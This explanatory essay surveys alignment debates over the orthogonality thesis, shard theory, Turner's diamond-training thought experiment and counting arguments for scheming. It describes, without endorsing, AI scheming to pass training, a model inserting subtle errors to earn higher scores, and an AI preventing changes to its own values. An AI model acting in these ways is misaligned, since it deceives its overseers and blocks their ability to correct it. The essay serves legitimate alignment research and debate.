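# Shard theory, alignment optimists and whether the orthogonality thesis matters for trained AI

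## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and what do the optimists object to?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, where a final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in a 2012 paper. Häggström (2021) finds the same idea, less explicitly, in a 2008 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Häggström also regards Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as a long elaboration of the argument that the thesis supports.

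Müller and Cannon, two philosophers who examined that argument, reduce it to two premises: AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control, and any level of intelligence can go along with any goal. The conclusion is that AI threatens human survival. The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, matters because if great intelligence always brought good values, losing control to a superintelligent machine might not be so bad.

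Quintin Pope, Nora Belrose and Alex Turner, three AI researchers, think that arguments of this kind make a mistake in moving from the thesis to conclusions about real AI systems. In their view, training and its data shape what an AI values, so we can learn little about the minds people build from a claim about all possible minds. They disagree about exactly where the mistake is, and part of the difficulty is that people use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three different claims.

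### The paperclip maximiser

The stock example is an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom's thesis amounts to the possibility claim that such a mind could exist and be brilliant. Yudkowsky argues for this claim in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend). If an alien offered you a million dollars for every paperclip you made, you would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many. Which plan would yield the most paperclips is an ordinary factual question, and a mind that can answer it for money could also answer it because it wants paperclips. The claim is true if even one possible design would produce such a mind.

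Yudkowsky's strong form adds that this mind need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient. On this view, the only difficulty in having an agent pursue a goal is working out how to achieve it. The strong form excludes goals that no agent could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The thesis would be false if a paperclip maximiser needed a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and if that blind spot made it less intelligent than an agent making paperclips for pay.

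On the probability reading, the thesis is a forecast that intelligence and goals will be uncorrelated in the systems people actually build, or that the goals will mostly be bad. The first superintelligence would then probably want something about as alien to us as paperclips. Yudkowsky defines the thesis as a claim about which designs are possible, with no forecast about which ones people will build. The possible designs include AIs that make paperclips and also AIs that are nice.

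His supporting arguments also concern what a mind could be like once it exists, not how it came to exist. If a million bits describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so the claim "some mind has this property" has that many chances to be true. He concedes that this argument is very generic, since it works for any property. A paperclip maximiser would not fall behind for lack of curiosity, because it would do science whenever science led to more paperclips. It would also keep its goal. Just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he could foresee the murders, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become benevolent because it could foresee that fewer paperclips would be made.

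### What the optimists say

The optimists start from how developers make current systems. A language model such as ChatGPT is built on a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next word in a very large body of mostly human text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent shifts the weights slightly in a direction that would have improved them. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model produces answers or actions, people or another program score them, and the weights shift to strengthen the computations behind the high-scoring ones. Nobody writes a final goal into the code at any stage, so any goals the model has came from this process.

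*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Pope, 2023) responds point by point to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky argued that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Pope's own estimate of doom was around 5%. Orthogonality comes up in his response to Yudkowsky's claim that the difficulty lies less in giving an AI our basic notions of morality than in getting it to copy one strawberry, down to the cellular level, without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope objects that this assumes alignment techniques should work equally well for any objective. He thinks that is clearly false for neural networks, where success in instilling a behaviour roughly follows the amount of data that demonstrates it. He adds that he would not want such techniques anyway, since they would make it easy to turn a language model into a paperclip maximizer.

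Pope rejects a further assumption about engineering methods, which someone could accept or reject regardless of their views on possible minds. His objection doesn't dispute the possibility claim. It doesn't obviously contradict the strong form either, because Yudkowsky allows in his Arbital entry that some designs take some goals more easily than others. His example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can only care about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal.

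Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, instead attacks inferences about what training produces ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The counting argument infers from the number of possible bad systems that training will probably produce one. Turner holds that this gives approximately no evidence that pretraining and reinforcement learning from human feedback will become unsafe. He also holds that *Superintelligence* misunderstood reinforcement learning, in which reward is a tool for adjusting the weights and need not be something the finished system seeks. These claims are all compatible with the possibility form of the orthogonality thesis.

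Belrose is the optimist who disputes the orthogonality thesis itself. Her *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) argues against a moratorium on AI development, and in the discussion below it she put the risk of existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2%. Later that year she and Pope published "AI is easy to control". Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that their essay puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The 5% and the 1% do not measure quite the same thing.

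*Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom* (Belrose, 2024), posted in March, is a long video conversation about the thesis between Belrose and the psychologist and philosopher Lance Bush. In the comments, Belrose wrote that the definitions of "intelligence" and "goal" that make the thesis trivially true are bad and unhelpful. So she thinks the thesis is false, and that it would be trivial even if it were true.

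Belrose wrote in the 2023 discussion that goals are "just somewhat useful fictions for predicting a system's behavior in some domains", which gives some idea of the definitions she would prefer. If a goal is a summary of behaviour and not a part inside the machine, it is less clear what it would mean to change the goal and keep the intelligence. Yudkowsky answers philosophers who define intelligence so that only agents with reasonable aims qualify. He argues that an agent able to build structures that capture all of a star's energy is just as powerful whatever we call it, and that a definition excluding the paperclip maximiser does not make it less dangerous. That seems right as a reply to those philosophers, but it is weaker against Belrose, who questions whether a network's knowledge and aims can be separated when it learned both from the same data.

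### A motte and a bailey?

Belrose made her best-known criticism in a September 2023 comment, where she wrote that the thesis is basically a "motte-and-bailey", meaning that its defenders assert a strong claim until challenged and then retreat to a weak one. The strong claim is the probability reading, and the weak one is that any combination of intelligence and goals is logically possible, which she called dubious but easy to defend.

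A commenter called RobertM replied under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that the orthogonality thesis does not involve a move from what an artificial mind could care about to what it is likely to care about. He then asked why anyone should believe that training will hit the target, given no specific reason to expect a sample from "an extremely tiny section of an enormously broad space". A year later another commenter, Arepo, pointed out that RobertM had made the move he denied. Bostrom's original claim was that an artificial mind *need not* care about the things we care about, whereas RobertM was discussing how likely it was to care.

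Arepo is only partly right, because RobertM did not derive his pessimism from the thesis alone. He argued separately that the only evidence for friendly goals comes from biological evolution, whose circumstances will not recur in AI training, and that nobody yet knows which goals will emerge in a superintelligent system or how to steer them. Those may be bad arguments, but they are additional to the thesis. Still, the exchange shows how easily a defence of the weak claim turns into an assertion of the strong one without either party pointing out the change.

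A critic of the thesis ran two very small online polls on what it implies about intelligence and goals, and the results are weak evidence that this confusion is common. In one, 14 of 16 people chose "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship". In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. Some of the 14 may have understood "no relationship" to mean only that neither intelligence nor goals logically implies the other.

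The fullest reply to Belrose came from a commenter on her 2024 post. The commenter said the thesis is the version she and Bush had called trivial, and that its authors meant it to be obvious. It only rules out the assumption that a smart AI must be good. The commenter agreed that people quote the thesis as if it showed that misalignment is likely, and that this produces a motte-and-bailey in practice, but argued that such misuse does not make the thesis false. The commenter could not recall Bostrom or Yudkowsky going from the thesis to that conclusion without further argument.

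Belrose thought Bostrom had clearly committed this fallacy. On her reading, chapters 7 and 8 of *Superintelligence* move from "possible" to "probable", and without that move there would be little need to mention so weak a thesis. The commenter replied with the most relevant passage they could find, in which Bostrom says that, given the thesis, we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share values such as benevolence or scientific curiosity. He adds that it is no less possible, "and in fact technically a lot easier", to build one that cares only about calculating the decimal expansion of pi. He takes this to suggest that, unless its developers make a special effort, the first superintelligence may have a "random or reductionistic final goal" of that sort.

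This passage does not support the charge of fallacy. Bostrom uses the thesis only for the claim that we "cannot assume" an AI will have particular goals. His further claim about which goals are likely rests on a separate engineering premise, that simple goals are "technically a lot easier" to build in. That premise supports less than he concludes from it, because it gives a reason to expect simple goals but not random ones.

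Whether the premise is true is a separate question. Belrose's 2023 essay suggests that it arose because the book mostly assumed that programmers would write an AI's values in by hand. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that the book also discusses machines that learn their values. Belrose replied that this was why she had written "mostly", and that what Bostrom had in mind there did not resemble a language model. If people write goals in code, computing pi takes a few lines, while nobody can specify human welfare. But a network pretrained on human writing has processed many examples of people caring about each other's welfare and very few of anyone devoting their life to the digits of pi. Belrose's critic, who defends Bostrom's logic, also thinks the premise is wrong, and partly blames Bostrom for the misreadings because the book never explicitly warns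 against the fallacy.

Belrose asks why anyone would bother to state such a weak thesis. The reason is that some writers reject it. They argue that an agent vastly smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would work out that certain things, such as paperclips, are not worth pursuing. The possibility claim is a useful reply to them. Filan's outline of the book's argument uses it this way, to support the step that a superintelligence "would not necessarily" share human interests. He grants that the argument has many "could"s, which need not add up to a high probability.

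### The strong form

The same commenter thought Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis was pretty obvious too, but Belrose called it pretty obviously false. She argued that knowledge and skills are not neutral between values, and that some goals are much harder to instil than others because the relevant training data are harder to get. In her view, Yudkowsky ignores the availability of data because he is still thinking of an older kind of AI, which programmers wrote by hand.

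Her critic granted most of this, including that present methods may well produce an AI that is better at pursuing some goals than others, and that a goal is harder to instil at all when the training data specify it poorly. But the critic took the strong form of the thesis to be about whether an AI tries to pursue a goal, rather than how well it does so.

That distinction is useful, but it does not fit Yudkowsky's text very well. On Arbital, he restates the strong form as a claim about competence, namely that an agent wanting an outcome for its own sake can be at least as good at bringing it about as you would be if aliens paid you to. This suggests a better reply to Belrose than the one she got. If there is little data on copying strawberries, an AI that copies them for pay will be bad at it, just like one that wants the copies for their own sake. A lack of skill that affects both equally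 counts as part of the goal's difficulty, which the strong form allows for.

Belrose's remaining objection is that the motive would be difficult to instill, and its force depends on how the strong form is worded. Yudkowsky's entry denies any extra difficulty "in the existence of" an agent with a given goal, while another version of the sentence in circulation denies any extra difficulty "in creating" one. Scarce data don't count against the strong form if it is about existence. But if it is about creating an agent, and agents are created by gradient descent on human text, then Belrose is right and the strong form is false for the systems people train.

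### The 2026 exchange

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, returns to the argument. It separates "logical orthogonality", the claim that a genius paperclip maximiser is a possible mind, from "empirical orthogonality", the claim that arbitrary dumb goals remain the plausible outcome after realistic training, self-modification and competition. Lumpenspace accepts the logical claim but rejects the empirical one, arguing that having to preserve a concept like "paperclip" as its understanding of physics changes puts an agent at a disadvantage, so it will tend to lose to agents that value intelligence and power directly. The essay does not offer the reassurance that Pope or Belrose does, because on lumpenspace's account the winning agents need not care about humans at all.

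A defender of the thesis replied in the comments that the essay was attacking something nobody had claimed. The defender called it "trivially false" that every goal is equally likely to come out of a competitive environment, and said that neither form of the thesis implies this. In the defender's view, both forms concern the constraints on someone who builds a mind from scratch with a deep understanding of intelligence, not what happens when people grow a mind or find one by a complicated search over programs. A commenter sympathetic to the essay was asked for cases in which people had used the thesis in the stronger way. The commenter described a familiar pattern, in which someone suggests that an AI might come to want something complex and interesting and others answer "but orthogonality thesis!", but did not point to a particular instance.

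The defender is right about likelihood, and the essay and the thesis do not conflict there. They may conflict about whether some goals are harder for an agent to keep than others. Yudkowsky's own entry says the thesis would be contradicted if agents had special difficulty ensuring that they kept pursuing their goals, unless the goal was being nice. The essay's exception is intelligence rather than niceness, but the strong form denies this sort of difference, where making paperclips is harder to keep as a goal than something else. The essay argues that this difference exists but does not measure it.

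With this reply, the defender also concedes a lot to the optimists. Gradient descent produces a mind by search, and nobody who runs it deeply understands the intelligence that results. If the thesis is only about minds that someone designs from scratch, then forecasts about trained networks have to come from an account of training.

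## How do the optimists think training gives an AI its values?

Pope and Turner started from people, the only example we have of a general intelligence with human values. In *Shard Theory*, a series of essays that began in July 2022, they and their colleagues proposed that people learn their values through reinforcement. Pope thinks this process is similar enough to how neural networks are trained that we can learn something about AI from it.

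They use "shard" to mean a learned influence on decisions, shaped by past reinforcement and active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a friend's smile. You tell a joke, your friend smiles, and the reward circuitry in your brain activates. This triggers credit assignment, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as "tell a joke" or "go and see my friend", so that they come more readily in similar situations. The result is a "friendship-shard", which inclines you to spend time with your friend when they are around but may do very little when you are alone at your desk.

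Most decisions activate several shards. If the friend invites you out when you had meant to finish some work, the friendship-shard makes you more likely to go, and another shard, built by years of praise for finishing things, makes you more likely to stay in. Turner describes shards as "bidding" for plans, a metaphor for each one making some plans more likely and others less so. In this picture, you have no single final goal like the paperclip maximiser's.

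In a 2023 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Pope added that people's values affect which plans they think of, as well as how they rank those plans. Someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of the building exploding and throwing her body clear, although that would also get her out.

He also explained why he wants AI to acquire values the way people do. We don't know everything that matters about human values, so he thinks it is safer to reproduce the process that made them. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph captures the painting's appearance better than a painter's copy would, but if the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint turned out to be what mattered, the copy would have some of it and the photograph none.

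That argument depends on how much of a person's values comes from innate drives and how much from learning. Pope holds that the genome builds reward circuits and that people learn most of their values, though he denies that the mind is a blank slate. Byrnes thinks innate drives matter much more. He finds the idea that adults shape children into kind people almost as absurd as the idea that adults give them four-chambered hearts. He guesses that the drives behind compassion would fill hundreds of lines of code, and says nobody knows what they are. If he is right, an AI could learn much as a child does and still not turn out kind, because it would lack the circuits that make kindness rewarding.

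*Shard Theory—is it true for humans?* (2024) compares the theory with work in psychology and neuroscience and raises a different problem. The emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but the theory leaves out top-down influences that may make value learning less tied to particular situations. For example, someone who decides on principle to stop lying may stop in many situations without being rewarded in each one.

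### What reward does

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner applies the same idea to artificial agents. Suppose developers reward a robot for putting away trash. On Turner's account, the reward is a number in the rule that updates the network's weights, and it strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour, such as recognising trash, looking for it and putting it away. If the robot comes to value anything, the most likely thing for it to value is something to do with trash. Turner thinks it is usually wrong to treat the reward as information the robot receives about how good a tidy room is, or to expect a clever enough robot to end up pursuing the reward itself.

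Pope makes a parallel claim about pretraining. A language model predicts text because gradient descent made it good at that, but he sees no sign that it *wants* to predict text. When a prompt tells a model that it can influence its future training data, the model doesn't simply pick the text that would be easiest to predict. He compares the model to water, which settles at the lowest point it can reach but never digs a lake bed deeper to sink further.

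In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope revisits an old dispute between Bill Hibbard and Yudkowsky. In 2001 Hibbard proposed building machines that would learn to recognise human happiness in faces and voices and receive positive reinforcement when people were happy. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the universe with "tiny molecular smiley-faces". Pope doubts that Hibbard's scheme would work, but he thinks the objection assumes that a trained agent seeks the highest possible output from its reward function. In his view, what the agent comes to value depends on which rewards it actually received and what it was thinking when it received them.

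Turner claims less than his title suggests. His claim concerns methods that adjust a network directly after rewarded actions. He expects agents to develop some interest in reward, but expects it to stay weak because they would come to understand their own training only after forming other values.

The AI researcher Sam Marks, commenting under Byrnes's post, describes a case where that order may not hold. Suppose a model has learned in pretraining that its overseers have a thumbs-up button, and in every training episode so far the button was pressed exactly when the human was happy. Marks thinks it isn't obvious whether the model would form values around the happiness or the button, since both ideas are about equally simple for a system that knows a lot about the world. He adds that the human case isn't especially reassuring, because many people develop addictions. This is a good objection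 to Turner's argument about timing, since a model pretrained on the internet has read about reward before it receives any.

### Training an AI to want diamonds

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) works through an imaginary case of training an AI to value diamonds. He wanted to see whether simple training methods could instil a chosen value that lasted, and he picked diamonds to avoid having to say what human values are. The training would count as a success even if the AI killed everyone, so long as it went on to make a lot of diamonds.

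Turner imagines a network that already has a concept of diamonds from pretraining and has learned to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom were going after diamonds. Developers reward it for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object. The presence of a diamond separates the rewarded approaches from the penalised ones, and the network already represents it, so Turner expects the updates to strengthen something like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it".

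The AI then trains on harder tasks, including mazes and chess games, each with a diamond at the end. Each task builds different skills, but the diamond-shard is involved in all of them and grows the most. Eventually the AI understands its training well enough to foresee that a change in its values would mean fewer diamonds, so it prevents the change. Yudkowsky's argument about Gandhi and the pill works the same way. The AI also has shards for power and for games, and weaker ones for reward and human approval. Turner stresses that this is not a pure diamond maximiser, which he thinks would be "extremely hard and anti-natural" to produce.

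Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that the diamond-shard would survive as the AI became more capable. He argued that rewarding a robot for approaching diamonds produces a stupid robot that approaches diamonds. The tasks that make it intelligent also reward understanding the world and using memory efficiently, so it may come to value those things too. It may also come to value glitter, or being close to diamonds rather than the existence of diamonds.

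Soares worries mainly about what happens when the AI reflects on this mixture. People who couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one by one can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices that inconsistency might decide to care about people who are out of sight, or that their reluctance to kill at close range was a mistake. How strong each feeling was beforehand doesn't determine which they choose.

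Turner partly addresses glitter, since he includes the sapphires and shiny objects to rule it out. He says much less about reflection. In his story, the shards reach a bargain that leaves each of them better off by its own standards, and the diamond-shards dominate because training made them strongest. He lists as an open question what would happen if the AI, having valued being near diamonds as a robot, discovered that it was really a program spread across a server farm.

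A commenter on Turner's post questioned his earlier assumption that gradient descent builds on whichever shard forms first. The commenter objected that each update strengthens every part of the network that would have helped. If very large networks maintain many candidate rules at once, forming first gives a shard less of an advantage than Turner supposes.

### The strawberry and the data

Pope is more doubtful than Turner about instilling unusual goals. He told AXRP that he "kind of" doesn't think a process for aligning an AI to an arbitrary goal exists. He said people arrived at the orthogonality thesis by introspecting and thinking in ways that did not predict deep learning. Filan asked whether introspection should be good evidence if brains work like deep learning systems. Pope answered that introspection reveals what a mind has learned, but the question is what different training would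 have produced. His answer is a reasonable warning about forecasts, but it doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's argument for the possibility claim, which relies on the premise that how to make paperclips is an ordinary factual question.

Yudkowsky gave the example of getting an AI to copy a strawberry. Pope replies in *My Objections* that nobody could raise a child to care about duplicating one strawberry and nothing else. A method that could instil so narrow a goal would have to work quite differently from the only process known to produce human values, and Pope sees no guarantee that such a method exists.

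Pope also argues that how well training works depends on how much relevant data there is. There are practically no examples of anyone duplicating a strawberry, but there are a great many of people acting on human values, and a fair number of chatbots being helpful and of people supervising AI. To duplicate a strawberry, he would train an AI on broad aims like following instructions, doing research and avoiding disruption, then have it work on the problem in many small steps under human supervision. The AI that finally made the copy would care about many things besides strawberries.

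Diamonds fall somewhere in between. People have wanted them for centuries, the concept is common in the pretraining data, and Turner adds more data about them. So his story doesn't contradict Pope's rule about data, but it suggests that developers could instil goals well outside ordinary human kindness if they tried.

A commenter replied that Pope had missed the purpose of the example. The strawberry stands for tasks that are easy to specify but need new science, as do some of the jobs people may want advanced AI to do. One such job is preventing anyone from deploying a dangerous AI, without holding back everything else. Nobody has done this before, so there are no demonstrations to learn from. The commenter also doubted whether the training that keeps a chatbot polite would keep an AI biologist from accidentally killing patients.

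Pope thought training could also shape an AI's biological work if developers applied the same kind of feedback to it. If they trained only the system's language, the effect on that work would depend on how well its words matched what it did. The training would carry over if the system planned in words and acted on those plans, but not if its words didn't describe its biological designs. This claim is more specific than "good behaviour generalises", and it means the optimists need some assurance that an AI's stated plans are its real ones.

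### Evolution and ice cream

Yudkowsky doubts that training can reliably give a system the values its developers intend, mainly because of human evolution. Natural selection favoured one thing, passing on genes, but produced people who care about many other things. He gives the example that our ancestors evolved to want honey and gazelle meat, but people now want ice cream, which has more sugar, salt and fat together than anything in the ancestral environment.

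Pope replies that evolution and gradient descent act on different things. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up how a person learns and what they find rewarding. In an AI, the training code corresponds to the genome, and the weights correspond to the connections between neurons, which store what a person has learned. Gradient descent changes the weights directly, but evolution hardly affects the connections, because children don't inherit what their parents learned. Pope compares evolution to someone trying to land a plane at a particular airport when they can only choose the shape of the fuselage before take-off. Ancestral humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not select for circuits that made them value it, whereas an AI will presumably have a concept of human values during training.

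Yudkowsky and Pope fit ice cream into this comparison differently. Yudkowsky treats humanity as one system, trained among gazelles and then put into a world with ice cream, where it wants something new. If AI is like that, good behaviour in the laboratory is little evidence of how it will behave outside. Pope treats ancestral and modern humans as two sets of learners with the same learning process. Ancestral humans ate gazelle, found it rewarding and came to like it, and modern humans did the same with ice cream. In his view, it is unsurprising that each group likes what it was rewarded for. His lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admits this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions and don't know exactly what those functions reward.

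One commenter restated Yudkowsky's point without the evolutionary history. Two rules, f and g, can agree on every training example but disagree about ice cream. A designer who wants g can only supply examples, and those examples fit f just as well. Pope answered that a modern person's training includes ice cream but not their ancestors' meals, so ice cream isn't an untested case.

He seems to be right about ice cream. But f and g are still a problem for AI, because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, and the optimists need some reason to expect an AI to learn the right one. Elsewhere in the comments, Pope points to inductive bias, a learning process's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. He cites work on the language model RoBERTa in which longer pretraining shifted the model from shortcuts towards proper linguistic rules. This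 is encouraging, but a bias towards the right rules of grammar is not strong evidence of a bias towards the right values.

Other commenters disputed the claim that developers have more control than evolution did. One argued that once a deployed AI is learning from experience, developers no longer choose which actions to reward. They have chosen "the reward mechanism, not the reward", which puts them in the same position as evolution. Pope replied that developers can pick the training data, correct mistaken rewards and collect new examples when they see a problem, whereas evolution could not intervene within a lifetime. Another commenter suggested that deployed systems needn't learn while in use. They could record whatever surprised them, and developers could later retrain them on simulations of it. The relevance of the comparison with evolution therefore depends partly on how much developers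 let AIs learn without oversight.

### "AI is easy to control"

Later in 2023 Pope and Belrose argued more generally that AI can be controlled. They call an AI a "white box" because its developers can read and alter every weight, and can use gradient descent to calculate which changes would produce a desired behaviour. Nobody can do that to a brain, so parents have to rely on example, reward and punishment, yet most people turn out reasonably decent. Developers can also choose everything an AI sees, reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

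The optimists argue that an AI's secret plan to kill people should not last long during training, because gradient descent would repurpose the circuits behind it for something that improved performance. They also expect human values to be easy to learn from data that are full of them, so an AI would be aligned long before it was capable enough to destroy civilisation. Each generation of AI could then help to control the next.

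In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, written after skimming the essay, Soares (2023) objected that having the weights is a long way from understanding them. He also expected that people who gained that understanding would learn how to make AI more capable before they learned how to align it. Pope answered that Soares had misread the argument, since gradient descent works even if nobody understands the network. Byrnes suggested dropping the terms "white box" and "black box" and agreeing that it might take decades to explain why a model wrote "apple" and not "banana", even though its developers can inspect and adjust every weight.

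Pope is right in the sense he intended, but this kind of control is only as good as the score that gradient descent improves. Marks, who agrees with much of the essay, worries that human evaluators will reward what looks good to them instead of what is good. A capable model might then learn to insert subtle errors that earn a higher score. Full access to the weights doesn't help with this, and might mean the model learns the wrong behavior faster.

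Soares's other objection was that Pope and Belrose had confused knowing what people want with caring about it. He wrote that an advanced AI will of course work out what humans want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. If developers trained an AI to think like John von Neumann, it might reproduce his habits of thought so well that it noticed it wasn't human and began to wonder whether it shared its users' aims.

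Pope said this was another misreading. Their claim was that human values are easy for a network to "hook up to decision making", not just easy to represent. A commenter pointed out that the essay's examples were about judging moral questions and picking up a moral rule, which is what Soares had called knowing. The distinction between knowing and caring matters because training penalizes a model for false beliefs about people, which make it predict them badly, but doesn't penalize it for not caring about people so long as it behaves as if it did.

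Another commenter asked what evidence of caring would ever satisfy the pessimists. GPT-4 carries out the tasks people give it, rather than only describing them. When a stranger helps you, you take it as some evidence that they care, even though they might have other motives. That seems fair, and it is a reason to count an AI's good behaviour in the optimists' favour. But good behaviour is weaker evidence of caring in an AI than in a stranger if the AI's options change as it becomes more capable, which was also Soares's concern about the diamonds.

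The idea that each generation could control the next also requires a strong kind of control: one commenter on Byrnes's post accepted the idea provided that every generation shares its overseers' aims. But developers might manage only to get useful work out of an AI while preventing it from doing serious harm, and an AI contained in that way can't be trusted to align its successor.

Byrnes's broadest objection is that the argument holds only for AI that resembles today's language models. A model that has only been pretrained imitates people automatically because it outputs whatever it predicts will come next, whereas people imitate each other only when they want to. Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to be more like a brain, with desires separate from its predictions, and to keep changing its weights as it thinks. It could work things out without new input, so controlling what it sees would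 achieve less, and the results of an experiment on it would be out of date as soon as it learned something new. He also notes that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. He attributes this to the brain using a cruder learning method than gradient descent, and he expects brain-like AI to use a similar method.

Belrose replied, "I flatly deny that our arguments depend on AGI being anything like an LLM" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and an LLM is a large language model). In her view, they apply wherever developers can use gradient descent or something similar to shape the system directly. She said developers could let an AI keep learning during experiments and see what happened, interrupt its reasoning, make it explain itself or return it to an earlier state. She also asked why anyone would expect the human reward system to erase all secret desires,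 and how we know that it doesn't erase some.

Her answer works for the part of the case that rests on access to the weights, but not for the part that rests on data. An AI that learned mainly by trial and error, with little human text, would have weights as open to inspection as any other AI's, but it would not have begun by absorbing millions of examples of people caring about one another. Pope's explanation of why kindness is easier to instil than a wish to copy strawberries would therefore not apply to it.

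## Does the range of possible goals tell us what training will produce?

Pope's optimism is based on the contents of the training data, while Yudkowsky's pessimism often starts from the number of possible minds. In the interview that Pope answered, Yudkowsky pictured the space of possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in "one tiny corner". If you accept this picture, it is natural to expect an AI to end up elsewhere in the sphere, wanting something we would not like.

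That conclusion requires an estimate of how likely training is to produce each goal, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't provide. Suppose there are a thousand possible goals and only one is friendly to people. If training is equally likely to produce each of them, the chance of a friendly AI is one in a thousand. But the chance could be 90% with the same thousand possible goals if training strongly favors the friendly one. Belrose's motte-and-bailey charge was about people who draw the conclusion without estimating these probabilities.

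Pope replies in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that the sphere is the wrong picture. Real data with many dimensions rarely fill the available space and mostly cluster in thin, tangled strands with huge gaps between them. He expects the same of the minds people can build in the near future. Few learning methods work well, and he thinks it is no coincidence that brains and leading AI systems both learn mostly by prediction, with some reinforcement. The data for training a powerful AI are also limited and come mostly from human writing.

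Pope cites two experiments. In one, researchers stitched together models from separate training runs, which suggests that the models represented their data in similar ways. In the other, researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers. He accepts that ordinary training, which adjusts every weight, is much less restricted, but he still expects it to reach only a tiny part of the space.

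This is good evidence against treating training as a random draw from all possible networks, but only weak evidence about values. An image classifier has hardly anything we would call a goal, and two models can represent the world in the same way but act differently, as a doctor and a poisoner might. A space with few dimensions can also contain very different minds, since a single number could determine whether a system helps people or harms them. Resembling humans doesn't guarantee good values either. One critic of the optimists pointed out that a psychopath's brain is far more like other human brains than any neural network is.

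People disagree about whether the pessimists reason from the size of the space of possible goals. Gyges argues in *Counting Arguments and AI* that they do, and compares them to creationists who calculate the odds of a protein assembling itself by chance. Those calculations ignore natural selection and how alike working proteins are. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% similar, so evolution didn't have to find each one from scratch.

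Gyges quotes a 2013 text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to which a superintelligence "with a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. (A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them.) That may well be true, but it is a forecast about trained AI only if training resembles random generation. Gyges has better evidence in a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, who write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". This claim is about trained systems, though we can't tell from this sentence alone whether they base it on counting possible goals.

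### Counting schemers

The most careful version of the argument concerns scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets it out roughly like this:

1. An AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score highly in training.
2. A schemer can score highly with almost any long-term goal.
3. So there are more possible schemers with high scores than possible non-schemers with high scores.
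4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second step works because good behaviour can serve many goals. An AI that wanted paperclips, and understood that it was in training, might answer questions helpfully so that its developers would deploy it without changing its goal. An AI that wanted diamonds or the digits of pi would have the same reason to be helpful.

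Carlsmith trusted the "hazy" version of the counting argument more. It says that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have reason to think training avoids them. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation, after ordinary training on varied, long, real-world tasks. He also warned that counting goals can neglect the selection pressure that training applies. A schemer has to keep working out how good behaviour serves its real goal, and this extra reasoning might lower its score.

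### The parallel with overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with an argument of the same form that has a false conclusion. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. To succeed on new examples it must implement a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything with them. More possible networks therefore overfit than succeed on new examples, so by this argument we should expect training to produce one that overfits. Before deep learning, many people did expect this of networks with more weights than training examples.

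They illustrate this with a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000 pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function assigns one of these sums to each pair, correctly or not, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions. The training set had 992 problems. A function that gets all of them right can still assign any of the 19,999 sums to each of the other 99,999,008 pairs, so there are about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 such functions.

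Only one of these functions is addition. A function picked at random would probably get about one new problem in 19,999 right. The share of functions that would get more than half of the new problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute. Yet networks trained on this task generalise to problems they haven't seen.

Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fail on examples outside the training set. These networks got almost perfect training scores but did no better than chance on new examples. Ordinary training produced a network that was 98.5% accurate on new examples, even though there were networks that did badly on them close by in the space of possible weights.

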